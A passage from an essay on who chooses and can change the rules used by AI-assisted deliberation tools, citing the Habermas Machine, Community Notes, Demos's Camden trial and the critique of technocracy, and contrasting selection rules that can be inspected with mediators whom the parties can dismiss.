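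| System | Who chose the rule | What other people could do | Who can change the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habermas Machine | DeepMind's researchers | Rank and criticize statements | Whoever runs the system |
| Community Notes | X | Write and rate notes, test the public code | X |
| Collective Constitutional AI | The researchers | Propose principles and vote on them | The researchers, or anyone who reanalyzes the public data |
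| US kidney allocation | The transplant network, under federal law | Comment on the rule itself | The transplant network, after consultation |

A town can't spend 20 years choosing a rule for one statement about speed limits. But a company or government that plans to use the same rule for thousands of deliberations has more reason and more time to consult widely.

Public bodies have begun trying digital deliberation with AI tools. In *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop*, the British think tank Demos describes its trial with the London borough of Camden. More than 1,200 residents answered a question about what would matter most if they or a loved one needed care. Their answers provided priorities for a group of 41 residents, selected at random to reflect the borough's population, who discussed the topic in three online sessions. The organizers then asked the wider public about the resulting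 ideas, and the group of 41 will draw the final conclusions.

This design gives residents the final say, but somebody or something first has to reduce 1,200 answers to a few priorities. The most common concerns may not be the most serious. Demos focuses instead on facilitation, such as whether small groups can manage without a trained facilitator. A council could publish its rule for selecting priorities along with the question, before anyone answers.

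### The charge of technocracy

Three of the four rules came from technology companies or from researchers working with one. The philosopher John Tasioulas, whom Palomo Hernández cites, calls the culture of AI technocratic because corporate elites decide which values to encode, outside democratic control. Oleart and Palomo Hernández apply this criticism to mediators. They suspect that large technology companies develop deliberative products partly to "citizenwash" their pursuit of profit, and they object to treating these companies as both part of the problem and part of the solution. Better engineering wouldn't satisfy them. They quote the philosopher Daniel Innerarity, who holds that democracy's ultimate legitimacy comes from "popular authorisation" rather than from how good its decisions are.

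Their remedy is to strengthen political parties, trade unions and social movements, which can put pressure on those in power, instead of improving small assemblies. A town may well need both, and a union with thousands of members needs a way to work out what they think. The suspicion about companies' motives is hard to test. The Habermas Machine's designers say they don't intend to use it publicly.

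Developers can reply that people can contest a visible, adjustable rule more easily than a human mediator's judgment. A mediator who drafts a compromise may not know exactly why she favored one side's wording. With a formula, cluster C can recalculate the result and show the council that the average would have selected S2, while the worst-off rule would have selected S3. The council could then change the rule.

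This advantage is real, but it covers only the selection rule. Cluster C can't recalculate what the generator didn't write, and a company that hosts the model may update the generator without telling the town. The comparison also leaves out that the parties to a dispute usually agree on a human mediator and can dismiss her if they lose confidence. Being able to inspect a rule is not much of a substitute for being able to reject it, and Innerarity's point is about authorization.

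The charge is therefore strongest when a company both designs the rule and decides that a public body will use it, and weaker when people adopt a rule for themselves, whoever invented it. Debian's developers voted in 2003 to add the Schulze method to their project's constitution. The vote required a three-to-one majority, and they can remove the method in the same way. DeepMind's researchers later chose the same method for the Habermas Machine, and the participants had no vote on that choice.
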